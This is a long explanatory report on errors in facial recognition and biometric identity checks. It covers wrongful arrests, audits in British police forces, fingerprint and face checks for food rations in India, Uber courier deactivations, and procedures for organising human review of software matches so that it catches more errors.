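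Fargo police have blamed the delay partly on poor communication. They say they first heard on 5 December that Lipps was in custody, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman's Wrongful Jailing*. By then she had been in the local county jail for five weeks. Zibolski at first defended the investigation, noting that a prosecutor had reviewed the case and a judge had approved her extradition. He later acknowledged mistakes and said that a supervisor might have asked for further steps before the file went to the prosecutor. Particle.news' *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match* reports that when detectives eventually sent the surveillance pictures to the state's analysts, the search returned other possible suspects. Those names were not proof either, but having several candidates in the file would have made it harder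 to treat Lipps as the only one.

In England, Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes when a search of the national database matched a CCTV picture to Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, about 100 miles away. On 8 January 2026 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Automated facial recognition software*), Hampshire officers arrested him at home at Thames Valley's request. According to Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but the officers took him into custody and held him for nearly ten hours.

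Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18, had no beard, and had lighter skin and a bigger nose than he did. He also says the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him knew he was not the suspect once they had looked at the footage and his picture. Their colleagues had seen a match with a database photograph from 2021, when police had arrested him, also wrongly, after someone attacked him on a night out. He would have been 21 or 22 then, much closer in age to the man in the footage than he was in 2026. His solicitor says in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that the officers seem to have made no allowance for the years between.

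The Hampshire officers at his door could see what he currently looked like. It is not clear from the published accounts whether they had the CCTV picture with them, but it would have been easy to send, and comparing it with his face might have ended the matter there.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling. They said the arrest was lawful because it rested on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the match. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* calls this position confusing, which is partly because a visual check can leave the software's bias in place. At one setting in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software returned false candidates in 4.0% of searches for Asian subjects and 0.04% of those for White subjects, a ratio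 of 100 to 1. If officers then rejected four out of five false candidates in each group, false matches would remain in 0.8% and 0.008% of searches, still a ratio of 100 to 1. Officers can therefore assess every candidate fairly and still arrest far more innocent Asian people, because the software gives them more to assess.

### Counting the wrongful arrests

The ACLU's complaint, filed in its current form in July 2026, counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face searches. It names 14 people arrested since 2019 and Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale and who says the software picked the wrong man. Reason magazine, however, describes all 15 as arrests since 2019. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases as of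 March 2026, while the ACLU described a case that became public in April as the fourteenth.

The list includes a case only after it becomes public, which can take years. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021, and the case became public in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail, was arrested in St. Louis almost three and a half years before his case became public. For the 12 cases in which the complaint gives both dates, the median delay was between nine and ten months, so a count made in mid-2026 will have missed many of the arrests from the preceding year.

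Some people may never learn that a search was involved. Choudhury found out a week after his release, and only because he had complained. A defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or whose file records only that a witness identified him, may have no reason to ask. The count also leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many such people there have been in Britain. A list of incorrect matches can also exclude someone like the Jacksonville supermarket manager, whom police wrongly arrested even though the software had identified him correctly.

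The ACLU's count of wrongful arrests doesn't give an error rate, because no one has a national total of searches to divide it by. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that the figure is a record of documented cases, not an estimate. It can't show whether wrongful arrests are rare among searches, but the cases can show how the known ones happened. According to the complaint, which is one party's account in a lawsuit, every case involved an identification by eye without meaningful independent evidence. The cases that reach a campaigning organisation may also be the ones with the worst investigations, since there is no wrongful arrest to sue over if a detective catches a false match in time.

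### What inspectors found in British forces

Britain has better evidence on ordinary practice because its police inspectorate visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. It published its findings that November. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a possible match. Some others did not know that a result was intelligence, not evidence, according to extracts in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology and taken "inappropriate investigative action" as a result.

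Biometric Update reports that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches. The people who request them most often are therefore the most likely to misunderstand the results. These investigators may request more searches because they handle more shoplifting and burglary cases, where cameras often capture a face. Even so, training only the specialists who run the searches would miss the officers who act on the results.

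The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the national database alongside the inspection. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Respondents made up 13% of eligible users, and the rest may know more or less than they do. The survey covered people with access to the database, and existing training is aimed mostly at the operators among them, so detectives who only receive a name from an operator could well be less sure whether a match counts as evidence of identification.

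Audits ought to reveal such misunderstandings, but most forces were not doing them properly. Forces must audit 1% of their face search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which LBC quotes, account for all 43 forces in England and Wales:

| Audit record | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had appointed no auditor | 7 |
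| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Twelve forces audited at least the minimum number of files, and 31 did not, or could not show that they had. LBC reports only the first row as forces that had audited the correct number, which leaves out the ten that checked more than required.

Even full compliance would catch few wrongful arrests. Suppose searches led to ten of them in a year, and each force picked its 1% at random. The chance that auditors would see even one of the ten files is

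$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%.$$

A random audit can find common faults, such as searches without a stated reason. To find rare, serious ones, a police force would do better to examine every search that led to an arrest but no charge.

The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, which is unsurprising given the state of the records. They also found that forces had kept some custody pictures that the rules required them to delete, and that searches still included these pictures. This puts people who should no longer be in the database at risk of being wrongly matched to a suspect.

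HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, calls the search technology a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it properly. It says searches help forces identify suspects quickly, as well as missing people and the dead, and have reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in public appeals. An appeal exposes a person's face to people they know, so a search that replaces one can protect the privacy of someone who turns out to be innocent. However, forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. Without records of which leads were right, a force cannot show how much the searches help or harm.

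### Alerts on the street and in shops

Live and handheld face recognition leave much less time for checks, because the person is standing in front of the officer. But unlike a detective with an old photograph, the officer can look at the person's face, ask for a name and see a document. A mistake may then take up a few minutes of an innocent passer-by's time instead of months.

The task is also easier in one respect, because an officer in a live search for someone with an outstanding warrant mostly needs to confirm that the person is the wanted one. Eurasia Review distinguishes this kind of search from one that gives the first name to an unknown face. When that face comes from a crime-scene picture, even a correct identification leaves open what the person did. Police in Western Australia have a written rule that a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and they say an officer confirms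 each alert before stepping in. They reported 79 arrests in the first three months of their trial.

These safeguards depend on officers letting other evidence overrule the system's match. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST. Some forces are also exploring phone apps that let officers run a face search on someone they have stopped. ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* warns that a false match can lead to wrongful intervention, accusation or arrest. With a phone, the same officer may choose whom to photograph, take the picture, read the result and act on it without a colleague seeing the comparison first.

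In the United States, immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for their faces. In 2025 the news site 404 Media quoted Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, as saying that immigration officials had told the committee an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told it that an officer could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is Thompson's account, and he opposes the app. If officers do work this way, they lose the main advantage of meeting the person, which is that he can produce evidence the software does not have.

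In January 2026 the same site reported testimony from an Oregon court case that officers had scanned a detained woman twice and the app had returned two different names. At least one name had to be wrong, but an officer who scanned her only once would have had no reason to doubt the result. A single incident can't establish the app's error rate, but it shows why officers need to check a result from the street against something other than another photograph.

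Shop staff act on alerts with less training and fewer rules than police. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that between 2012 and 2020, software at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid flagged customers as shoplifters because of bad matches, disproportionately in neighbourhoods where most people were not white. Employees confronted some of these customers, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. No investigator or judge reviewed the alerts before employees acted on them, and a customer who left had no case file in which anyone might later notice the error.

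A shop can also correctly match a customer to a watchlist entry that should not be there. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports a former security guard's claim that shops using Facewatch, a British face recognition service, had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". The group says that over the previous year it had been in contact with 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged as criminals. The count leaves out anyone who was not in touch with the group. A more accurate algorithm makes things worse for people wrongly listed, because it recognises them more reliably when they come in. A guard who carefully compares the customer with the picture on the screen will not catch the error, because the two match.

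## Manual fallback and correction in benefits, work and public services

When people have to prove who they are to collect food, draw a benefit or start a shift, the usual harm comes from the system failing to recognise the rightful person, rather than from a false match as in a wrongful arrest. That person loses food, money or work until somebody corrects the error. A manual fallback, such as showing a document to a clerk, gives them another way to prove their identity. Which fallback will help depends on why the system failed.

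### A failed match and a wrong record

A biometric comparison can fail even when the record belongs to the right person. Manual work wears down fingertip ridges and older skin is drier, so a scanner may pick up too little detail to compare. Faces change with age, illness and pregnancy, and may no longer match the stored photograph. The phone used for the check may have a weak camera, or the operator may have taken poor prints when enrolling the person.

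People can also be denied benefits because a record is wrong, even when the fingerprint check works correctly. A clerk may have linked a woman's ration card to somebody else's identity number, so her fingerprint doesn't match the one on file. Or her fingerprint may match, but she still gets nothing because an official has deleted her household from the list.

| What went wrong | What can get the person served today | What prevents the next failure |
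|---|---|---|
| Worn fingertips | An iris scan, a code sent to a phone, or a document | Storing another trait, or waiving the fingerprint |
| Old photograph | A clerk who compares the person with a recent document | A new photograph |
| Weak phone, bad light or no signal | Another device, or a paper record of the visit | Better equipment |
| Card linked to the wrong person | Service on the strength of documents | Correcting the link |
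| Household deleted from the list | Provisional service | Restoring the entry, and checking others deleted for the same reason |

Scanning again helps with some failed matches but never with a wrong record. Suppose a correct record fails 10% of the time, independently at each attempt, while one record in 100 is wrong and always fails. After one failure, the chance that the record is wrong is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

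After three failures in a row it is 91%. In practice a worn fingertip may also fail every time, so the clerk learns more by checking a different trait than by scanning the same finger a fourth time. If the woman's iris matches, the record is hers and the finger caused the failed scans.

### The ration trial in Jharkhand

The best measurement of how a biometric requirement affects eligible people comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Households there buy subsidised grain from licensed dealers, but dealers sell some of the grain elsewhere, a loss economists call leakage. Officials tried to reduce leakage by requiring a member of each household to match a fingerprint against Aadhaar, India's national identity database, before collecting the grain.

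In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the effects of the fingerprint requirement, which the state introduced in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Dealers in some sub-districts began checking fingerprints while the others carried on as before, so the researchers could attribute differences between the two groups to the checks.

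In this randomised stage, leakage did not fall. The average household received about as much grain as before but spent slightly more time and money getting it. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the reform received about 10% less grain. That average could mean that every such household lost a little, or that one in ten got nothing. The loss also barely shows in the overall figures, because if a fifth of households lose 10% of their grain, the average for everyone falls by only 2%.

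The lack of any effect on leakage makes sense if dealers stole mainly by giving short measure. A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop but not how much she received, so a dealer can hand over 22 kilos and record 25.

Leakage dropped sharply after the state began using the electronic sales records in 2017 to decide how much grain to send, but so did the amount of grain households received. If a shop had received 100 sacks and recorded sales of 85, officials assumed it had 15 left and sent 15 fewer the next month. A dealer who had already sold those 15 sacks on the open market had to make up the shortfall with his own money or by cutting his customers' rations. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the reforms as a whole reduced corruption, but that 1.5–2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

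In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published in Ideas for India, Jean Drèze and other critics object that summaries of the study wrongly implied there was experimental evidence that leakage fell after the checks began. They are right that there was none. Leakage fell with the second reform, which the state did not introduce at random, so the evidence comes from comparing figures before and after. The reform probably did cause much of the fall, because sending dealers less grain directly limits what they can steal. But stock control needs a reliable record of each sale, and fingerprinting is only one way to get it. On its own, the fingerprint requirement deprived some eligible households of food and produced no measurable saving.

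### India's exception rules and the people who apply them

In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl named Santoshi Kumari died in Jharkhand after officials had cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria. The next month the agency that runs Aadhaar told welfare departments not to deny people benefits because a biometric check had failed. For a household benefit, another family member could try. Staff could also use an iris scan or a one-time code sent to a phone. If nothing worked, they should accept documents instead and record the case in an exception register, which the department should monitor for abuse.

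These rules assume that the shop has an iris scanner, that the customer has a phone and that the dealer is willing to make the effort. A dealer who serves a customer without using the machine may later have to account for the missing grain, but if he turns her away, he has to explain himself only if she complains.

Face checks have since spread to the take-home rations that India's Integrated Child Development Services gives mothers and young children through local centres called anganwadis. According to The New Indian Express' *Over 52% eligible beneficiaries receive Take-Home Ration using facial recognition system*, the government made face checks compulsory for these rations at nearly 200,000 centres from 1 July 2025, and for registering all beneficiaries from 1 August.

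BOOM's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (2026) describes a worker scanning a woman's face with her phone and getting the message "Face not matched". The worker asks her to take off her headscarf, wipe away sweat and stand nearer the door, and after ten minutes the phone matches her face. Other women go home without food because they no longer look like their identity photographs, which were taken years earlier. The government had already encountered some of the practical problems in its 2024 pilot, including phones with little memory and one-time codes that did not arrive. A one-time code is therefore a weak fallback where phones and signal are poor.

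BOOM probably overstates the role of Google's ML Kit, which a researcher found in the government's app, when it says the software decides who gets food. Google replied that ML Kit can detect a face but cannot identify whose it is, and the ministry says the app relies on Aadhaar's facial authentication. Poor detection could still stop a check before any comparison takes place, and the remedy would be a better phone or better light rather than a new identity photograph.

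Nobody outside the government can tell how many people the checks have turned away. By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of about 47.3 million eligible people (59%) had received rations through the face system, although the ministry gave the share as 52.68%. BOOM treats the rest as a sign of exclusion, but they may also include people who never came to collect and people whom staff served without the app.

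By February 2026, 97.01% of 47.7 million eligible people had completed identity registration and face matching, leaving about 1.4 million who had not, according to Zee News' *அங்கன்வாடி மையங்களில் வரும் முக்கிய மாற்றம்!*, a report in Tamil. People who have completed the process can still fail later. A woman who matches her photograph in the third month of pregnancy, for example, may not match it in the eighth. The ministry has published neither the number of fraudulent claims the checks have stopped nor any test of their accuracy on pregnant women, so the refusals cannot be weighed against any measured benefit.

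Under the rules, a parent or guardian can take the face check for a child under six, and the child does not need an Aadhaar number. BOOM's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) reports that staff in three states nevertheless felt growing pressure to enrol children with their own numbers. One four-year-old in Jharkhand had dropped out of the system because her mother's face no longer matched an old photograph and the girl could not get her own number. The government did not recognise the birth certificate from the private hospital where she was born. A new photograph of the mother would have solved the first problem, and the girl would then not have needed her own number.

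Shyamla Devi, who runs the girl's centre, said that 12 children had been removed from the app. She had been told to strike off at least four of them because their mothers' face checks kept failing. She went on feeding them from whatever the centre received. This is a manual fallback of a kind, but it leaves less food for the other children. If a centre receives food for 36 children and feeds 48, each gets three quarters of a portion. It also hides the failure from the ministry, whose data don't show any hungry children or extra meals.

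Retired government employees in India have more choice. They must prove every year that they are still alive, and since 2021 they have been able to do this with a face scan on a phone, a method the government promoted again in November 2025. If the app rejects them, they can use a fingerprint or iris scan instead, or give the bank a paper certificate. If the pension stops because the certificate is late, the bank pays the arrears once the certificate arrives. Arrears are a weaker remedy when the benefit is food, because food provided months later cannot make up for meals a child has missed.

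### Selfies before a shift

Uber Eats, the food delivery service, asks couriers to take selfies to check that the account holder is the one working. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, lost his account on the evening of 30 April 2021. Uber first accused him of sharing the account, then told him before midnight that he had failed a face check. He replied that the algorithm seemed racist and asked for a person to look at his photographs. The next morning Uber said its decision stood because of "continued mismatches".

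Uber later gave a different account, which a judge set out in Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022). Uber said its software had never rejected Manjang. He had 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021, and he chose the computer for 36 of them and passed each time. He chose human reviewers for the other seven, and in December they rejected one of his selfies. According to Uber, four login attempts in late April triggered the deactivation because their locations and times suggested that two people were using the account.

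The judge had seen no documents about the log-ins. Manjang also argued that Uber's records left out selfies the app had made him retake. The judge refused to throw out his race discrimination claim, and the case settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software or the reviewers had treated him unfairly. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* presents the case as one about problematic AI checks, although human reviewers made the mistaken rejection if Uber's account is right.

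Under Uber's procedure, a rejection required at least two of three reviewers to agree. If each wrongly rejects a genuine selfie with probability *e*, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a wrong majority is

$$3e^2 - 2e^3,$$

or 2.8% when *e* is 10%. But Uber later recovered the rejected selfie and found that it was dark and probably did show Manjang. All three reviewers would have had the same dark picture, which makes it likely that they would make the same mistake. A fresh selfie in better light would have been worth more than a third opinion on the old one.

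Frequent checks also raise a courier's overall risk of wrongful rejection, even when the error rate per check is low. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a genuine courier, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one rejection in 43 checks is 35%, and of two or more, 7%. At the time, a second failure at any point after the first led to deactivation unless the courier appealed successfully. With one equally accurate check a year, it would take 43 years to reach the same risk.

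Uber says Manjang's complaint went by mistake to a support team that had no access to the face-check records, instead of to the independent review team. The support team sent him standard replies. When Uber did review the December rejection, staff could no longer view the selfie for privacy reasons. They could not confirm the failure, so they restored his account, 139 days after he lost it. Nobody told him it had been restored, and he filed his claim 12 days later.

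BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Manjang still works for Uber Eats and that Uber says its checks include "robust human review". The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* records similar complaints from delivery workers in the United States, who say they lost their accounts after changing their appearance. The $5.2 million settlement it also mentions was about unpaid wages.

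### What Uber could show about its reviewers

A Dutch district court examined a similar claim of human review more closely, in a case about alleged fraud rather than face checks. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts and told them the decision was final. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company said that specialists investigated each fraud signal and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

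The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court knew of no example in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and then based its decision on the conversation. It did not find the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court held that software alone had made the decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber had given those three no details of their alleged misconduct, so they could hardly have offered evidence against the allegations.

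The ruling was based on what Uber failed to prove, so it doesn't establish that the reviewers never thought about a case. Records of how often they overruled the software, and on what evidence, would have shown whether they considered the cases better than a description of the procedure. The court also ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind its decisions. In October 2023 the district court found that the company had not complied for two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

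In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the deactivations to between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that helped with the case, says the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or removed them for low ratings. Uber told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it would appeal and that its policies include human review.

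### Waiting for a video call

The referee on an ID.me video call can ask an unemployment claimant for different evidence, which Uber's reviewers could not do. But congressional investigators reported in 2022 that waits for these calls had averaged more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states using the service at one point in 2021. A claimant who has borrowed a phone may have to give up during a wait that long, while one with a home computer can leave the call open and do something else.

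A small rise in the failure rate can make queues like this grow quickly. Suppose 100,000 people claim each week, 10% of them fail the automated check, and each call takes 15 minutes. That makes 10,000 calls, or 2,500 hours of work, which 100 referees can just manage if each spends 25 hours a week on calls. If the failure rate rises to 12%, another 2,000 people join the queue every week. After four weeks 8,000 people are waiting, and clearing them would take all the referees most of a week even if no one else called.

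A surge in claims has the same effect, and surges come when people are losing their jobs and most need the money. An agency that buys an automated check therefore needs to plan its manual fallback for the worst months, because the average failure rate gives little idea of how long the queue can get.

### Fraud through the fallback

Agencies have good reason to worry that a generous fallback will let in fraud, because organised thieves can exploit weak checks quickly. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, when states often paid claims with little proof of identity. ID.me's chief executive had claimed a loss of $400 billion, which the congressional investigators called baseless.

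People who reach the fallback are also more likely to be frauds than people who apply, because the automated check has already let most genuine claimants through. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of genuine claimants and stops 90% of impostors:

| Impostors among 10,000 claimants | Genuine people rejected | Impostors rejected | Share of rejections that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 198 | 90 | 69% |
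| 3,000 | 140 | 2,700 | 5% |

Most people who ask for help in an ordinary week are who they say they are, but almost none are during an organised attack. If staff keep approving requests as readily during an attack, they will pay out a great deal of money to thieves.

Besides exploiting the manual fallback, impostors can change the record that the check relies on. In 2019 London's transport regulator found that unauthorised drivers had uploaded their own photographs to other drivers' Uber accounts and made at least 14,000 trips. Passengers who compared the driver with the picture in the app would have seen a match. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh in 2018, investigators found that people had changed the Aadhaar numbers linked to other households' ration cards so that somebody else's fingerprint would release the grain. Deceiving a clerk gets an impostor one ration, but changing the stored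 record lets him pass every later check and makes the rightful owner start to fail.

Controlling who can change a record and logging each change would have made both frauds harder, whereas removing the fallback would not have stopped either.

### What a usable correction path contains

A fallback first needs another proof of identity that works on the spot and doesn't fail for the same reason as the original check. A second selfie in the same dark room adds little, but a document, an iris scan or a person who knows the claimant may add a lot. An anganwadi worker who has known a mother for years is probably a better judge of her identity than software comparing her face with an old photograph. But the worker could also invent beneficiaries and sell their food. A register that records the worker, the recipient and the reason for each exception lets an auditor visit a sample of households and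 ask whether the food arrived.

If the question can't be settled at once, the agency has to decide whether to pay in the meantime. Let *g* be the chance that the person is genuine, *H* the harm of wrongly withholding the payment and *L* the loss from paying an impostor. Provisional payment is worthwhile when

$$gH > (1-g)L.$$

With the figures in the first row of the table above, the harm to a genuine claimant need only be about half the loss to fraud, but with those in the second row it has to be over 19 times the loss. An agency can keep *L* small by paying a week at a time or handing over one month's ration. A delivery platform can similarly leave a courier's account open during the review, perhaps with an extra check at the start of each shift. A benefit office under attack might reasonably suspend provisional payments for new claims while keeping them for people it has paid for years.

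The person who reviews the case needs evidence that the first decision did not take into account, and the power to overrule it. The support agents who handled Manjang's case could see neither the rejected selfie nor the reason for the deactivation. A courier accused of sharing an account cannot show that he was travelling or using a new phone unless he knows which log-ins looked suspicious. Telling him may help a real account-sharer avoid detection next time, so a company has some reason to withhold the exact rule that flagged the account. The time and place of the log-ins would usually be enough for him to respond.

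Deadlines often apply only to the claimant. California may give someone ten days to send in identity documents, but that doesn't limit how long the review takes. The agency needs its own deadline, with an automatic consequence for missing it. If the account reopens or payment resumes after, say, two weeks, delay affects the organisation that can hire more reviewers. Fraudsters could exploit this by flooding the agency with appeals, so automatic payment may need a cap or an exception for claims that share a bank account or device with a known fraud.

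Finally, someone has to correct the record. A mother who gets her ration today because a worker vouched for her will fail again next month if the old photograph stays in the database. An impostor would also want to replace the photograph, so a second official should approve the change after seeing other evidence of identity, and a notice should go to the contact details already on file. If the fault was a deletion or a wrong link, the agency should look for other people affected by the same batch of changes, many of whom will not have complained. The person also needs to be told when the record is corrected. Uber restored Manjang's account without telling him, so for a time he could have worked but didn't know it.

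## Ways to organise review so that it catches more errors

As well as correcting records after a mistake, organisations can change the review itself so that fewer wrong matches get through. The Federation of American Scientists considers it easier in the near term to improve how people use face recognition than to remove bias from the software, but warns that having a person confirm each result is not enough.

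Psychologists have proposed many remedies, each aimed at a particular mistake. A reviewer trained to compare ears can still defer to a match score of 98, and hiding the score won't help a reviewer who can't tell two strangers apart.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's

An agency can keep the software's answer from influencing a reviewer by withholding it until the reviewer has compared the faces and recorded their own answer. The reviewer can still change their mind, but the first answer stays on file.

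Studies of other kinds of decision suggest that people are less likely to follow a machine's bad advice if they give their own answer before seeing it, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026). For faces, the paper reports that early results show no significant change in overall accuracy, though the order does affect how people rely on the machine and how confident they are. The volunteers in the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues also answered first, and when the machine wrongly contradicted them, they still switched to its answer about 40% of the time.

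The main benefit may therefore be the record of what the reviewer answered before seeing the software's result. If the reviewer answered "probably different" and changed that answer after the screen showed "match", a detective can see from the record that the final answer adds little to the software's. Reviewers may not notice this influence. Barragan and colleagues found that face masks made volunteers less accurate and more than doubled the influence of the machine's labels, yet the volunteers felt just as sure of their answers. An agency that wants to average human and machine ratings also needs the reviewer's first answer.

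At ten seconds a comparison, a border post with 10,000 travellers a day would need about 28 hours of staff time a day to judge every face first, which would defeat the purpose of automatic gates. A police unit that reviews a few dozen lists a day could spare the time.

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

The most cautious design that Stewart and Kukucka describe hides every score and puts the candidates in random order, so that reviewers can't favour the top candidate. Some fingerprint specialists have proposed the same for their own searches. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment gives only weak support for hiding scores, because the scores changed how alike the faces seemed but not whom people chose.

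Shuffling may also cause misses. In the fingerprint research by Dror and Wertheim, examiners missed more matching prints on shuffled lists. But those examiners believed the software had set the order, so they had a reason to skim the lower places. Reviewers who know the order is random don't have that reason, but they do have more work. If a shuffled list of 50 contains the right record, a reviewer who stops on finding it will look at 25 or 26 faces on average, instead of one or two when the software has ranked it near the top.

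A match score is often better evidence than the reviewer's own eye, but the software has already used much of that evidence to choose the candidates. If it picks 50 from 19 million records, everyone on the list is there because of a high score, so hiding the scores removes only the differences among those 50. Those differences can matter, particularly when one candidate scores far above the rest. This is a good argument against hiding scores permanently, but not against waiting to show them until the reviewer has answered.

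Seeing the similarity score early doesn't seem to help people catch the algorithm's errors. In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 volunteers judged 160 pairs of faces with the help of a real algorithm. For half the pairs they saw only "match" or "mismatch", and for the other half they also saw a similarity score as a percentage. The scores raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but only pairs the algorithm got right contributed to the improvement. On pairs it got wrong, people did slightly worse with the scores, though this difference could be chance because each format had only six wrong verdicts. The scores also made people more certain of their answers.

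Because the algorithm's errors clustered near the cut-off, people could often have used the percentage to spot likely errors, but they didn't. The system could instead send borderline pairs to a reviewer without a verdict. Kokje and colleagues suggest passing only these uncertain cases to people. This would save time, but it would let through a false match between two people who look almost identical, because the pair would score well above the cut-off.

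The form of the machine's output may also matter. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people who saw a score instead of a verdict were less inclined to answer "same". An agency that can't delay the output might therefore do better to show a score alone than to show it alongside a firm "match".

### Removing facts about the candidate

To reduce contextual bias, someone other than the reviewer can delete names, criminal records and addresses from the candidate list. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) cites research in which fingerprint experts learned about a suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time. Volunteers tested by Stewart and Kukucka were twice as likely to choose a candidate who had a record of similar crimes.

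That experiment measured the harm that background facts do. It had no group that saw the faces with no background facts, so it can't show how much better people would do if the facts were withheld. Still, withholding them during review has little downside, because the detective can receive them later and use them properly, for example by checking an alibi.

The date of the stored photograph should stay visible to the reviewer. A reviewer who doesn't know that a picture is five years old can't allow for ageing, which may have contributed to Alvi Choudhury's arrest in Southampton.

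### One candidate list, step by step

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) proposes a procedure that combines these measures and applies to expert decisions of all kinds. In an earlier version, forensic examiners had to study the crime-scene evidence before seeing anything from a suspect, and the changes they could make afterwards were limited. The expanded version also covers the order in which experts see all other information. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, they should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant to their task.

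To help laboratories apply this, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, designed a worksheet that rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on three scales. Low ratings mean that the examiner can safely see it early. They suggest these ratings, among others:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
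|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rankings and other output from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Suspect's background, such as criminal history | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings are Quigley-McBride and colleagues' own judgments, informed by studies of fingerprints, handwriting, DNA and other evidence. A laboratory could set a cut-off rating above which examiners never see an item, but the researchers don't say what it should be.

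They also describe how to handle the results of a fingerprint search. Adapted to faces, with a second reviewer added, their method would work like this for the New York robbery:

1. A colleague takes the detective's request and gives the reviewer only the camera still, without the detective's theory of the case.
2. The reviewer writes down what the still shows: a notch in the left ear, a receding hairline, a mouth too blurred to use. If the still shows too little, the review ends here.
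3. The colleague runs the search and gets 20 candidates. They remove the names, records and scores, leave the date on each photograph, shuffle the list and keep a key to the original order.
4. The reviewer compares the candidates one at a time and records an answer and a reason for each. They reject 19 and mark the eighth "probably the same".
5. The colleague reveals the scores and ranks. The reviewer's choice was 14th, and the software's first choice was a man the reviewer had rejected because his ear has no notch. The reviewer may change either answer, but has to write down why.
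6. A second reviewer, who knows none of these answers, repeats the comparison with a newly shuffled list.
7. The detective receives both reviewers' first and final answers, the scores and the candidate's background, and starts looking for corroboration.

A reviewer who changes their answer in the fifth step could honestly give "the software ranked him first" as the reason. The detective would then know not to count the reviewer's final answer and the software's ranking as two separate pieces of evidence. The second step helps prevent reviewers from reading a candidate's features into the picture, as the FBI examiners did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

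The procedure takes more staff time, and a department with a single operator can't follow it as written. Software could do the hiding, shuffling and revealing automatically, so that only the second reviewer would add much staff time. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a 2026 review, finds it unclear how investigators could apply LSU-E at a crime scene. Applying it to a candidate list is easier because all the information reaches the reviewer through one screen.

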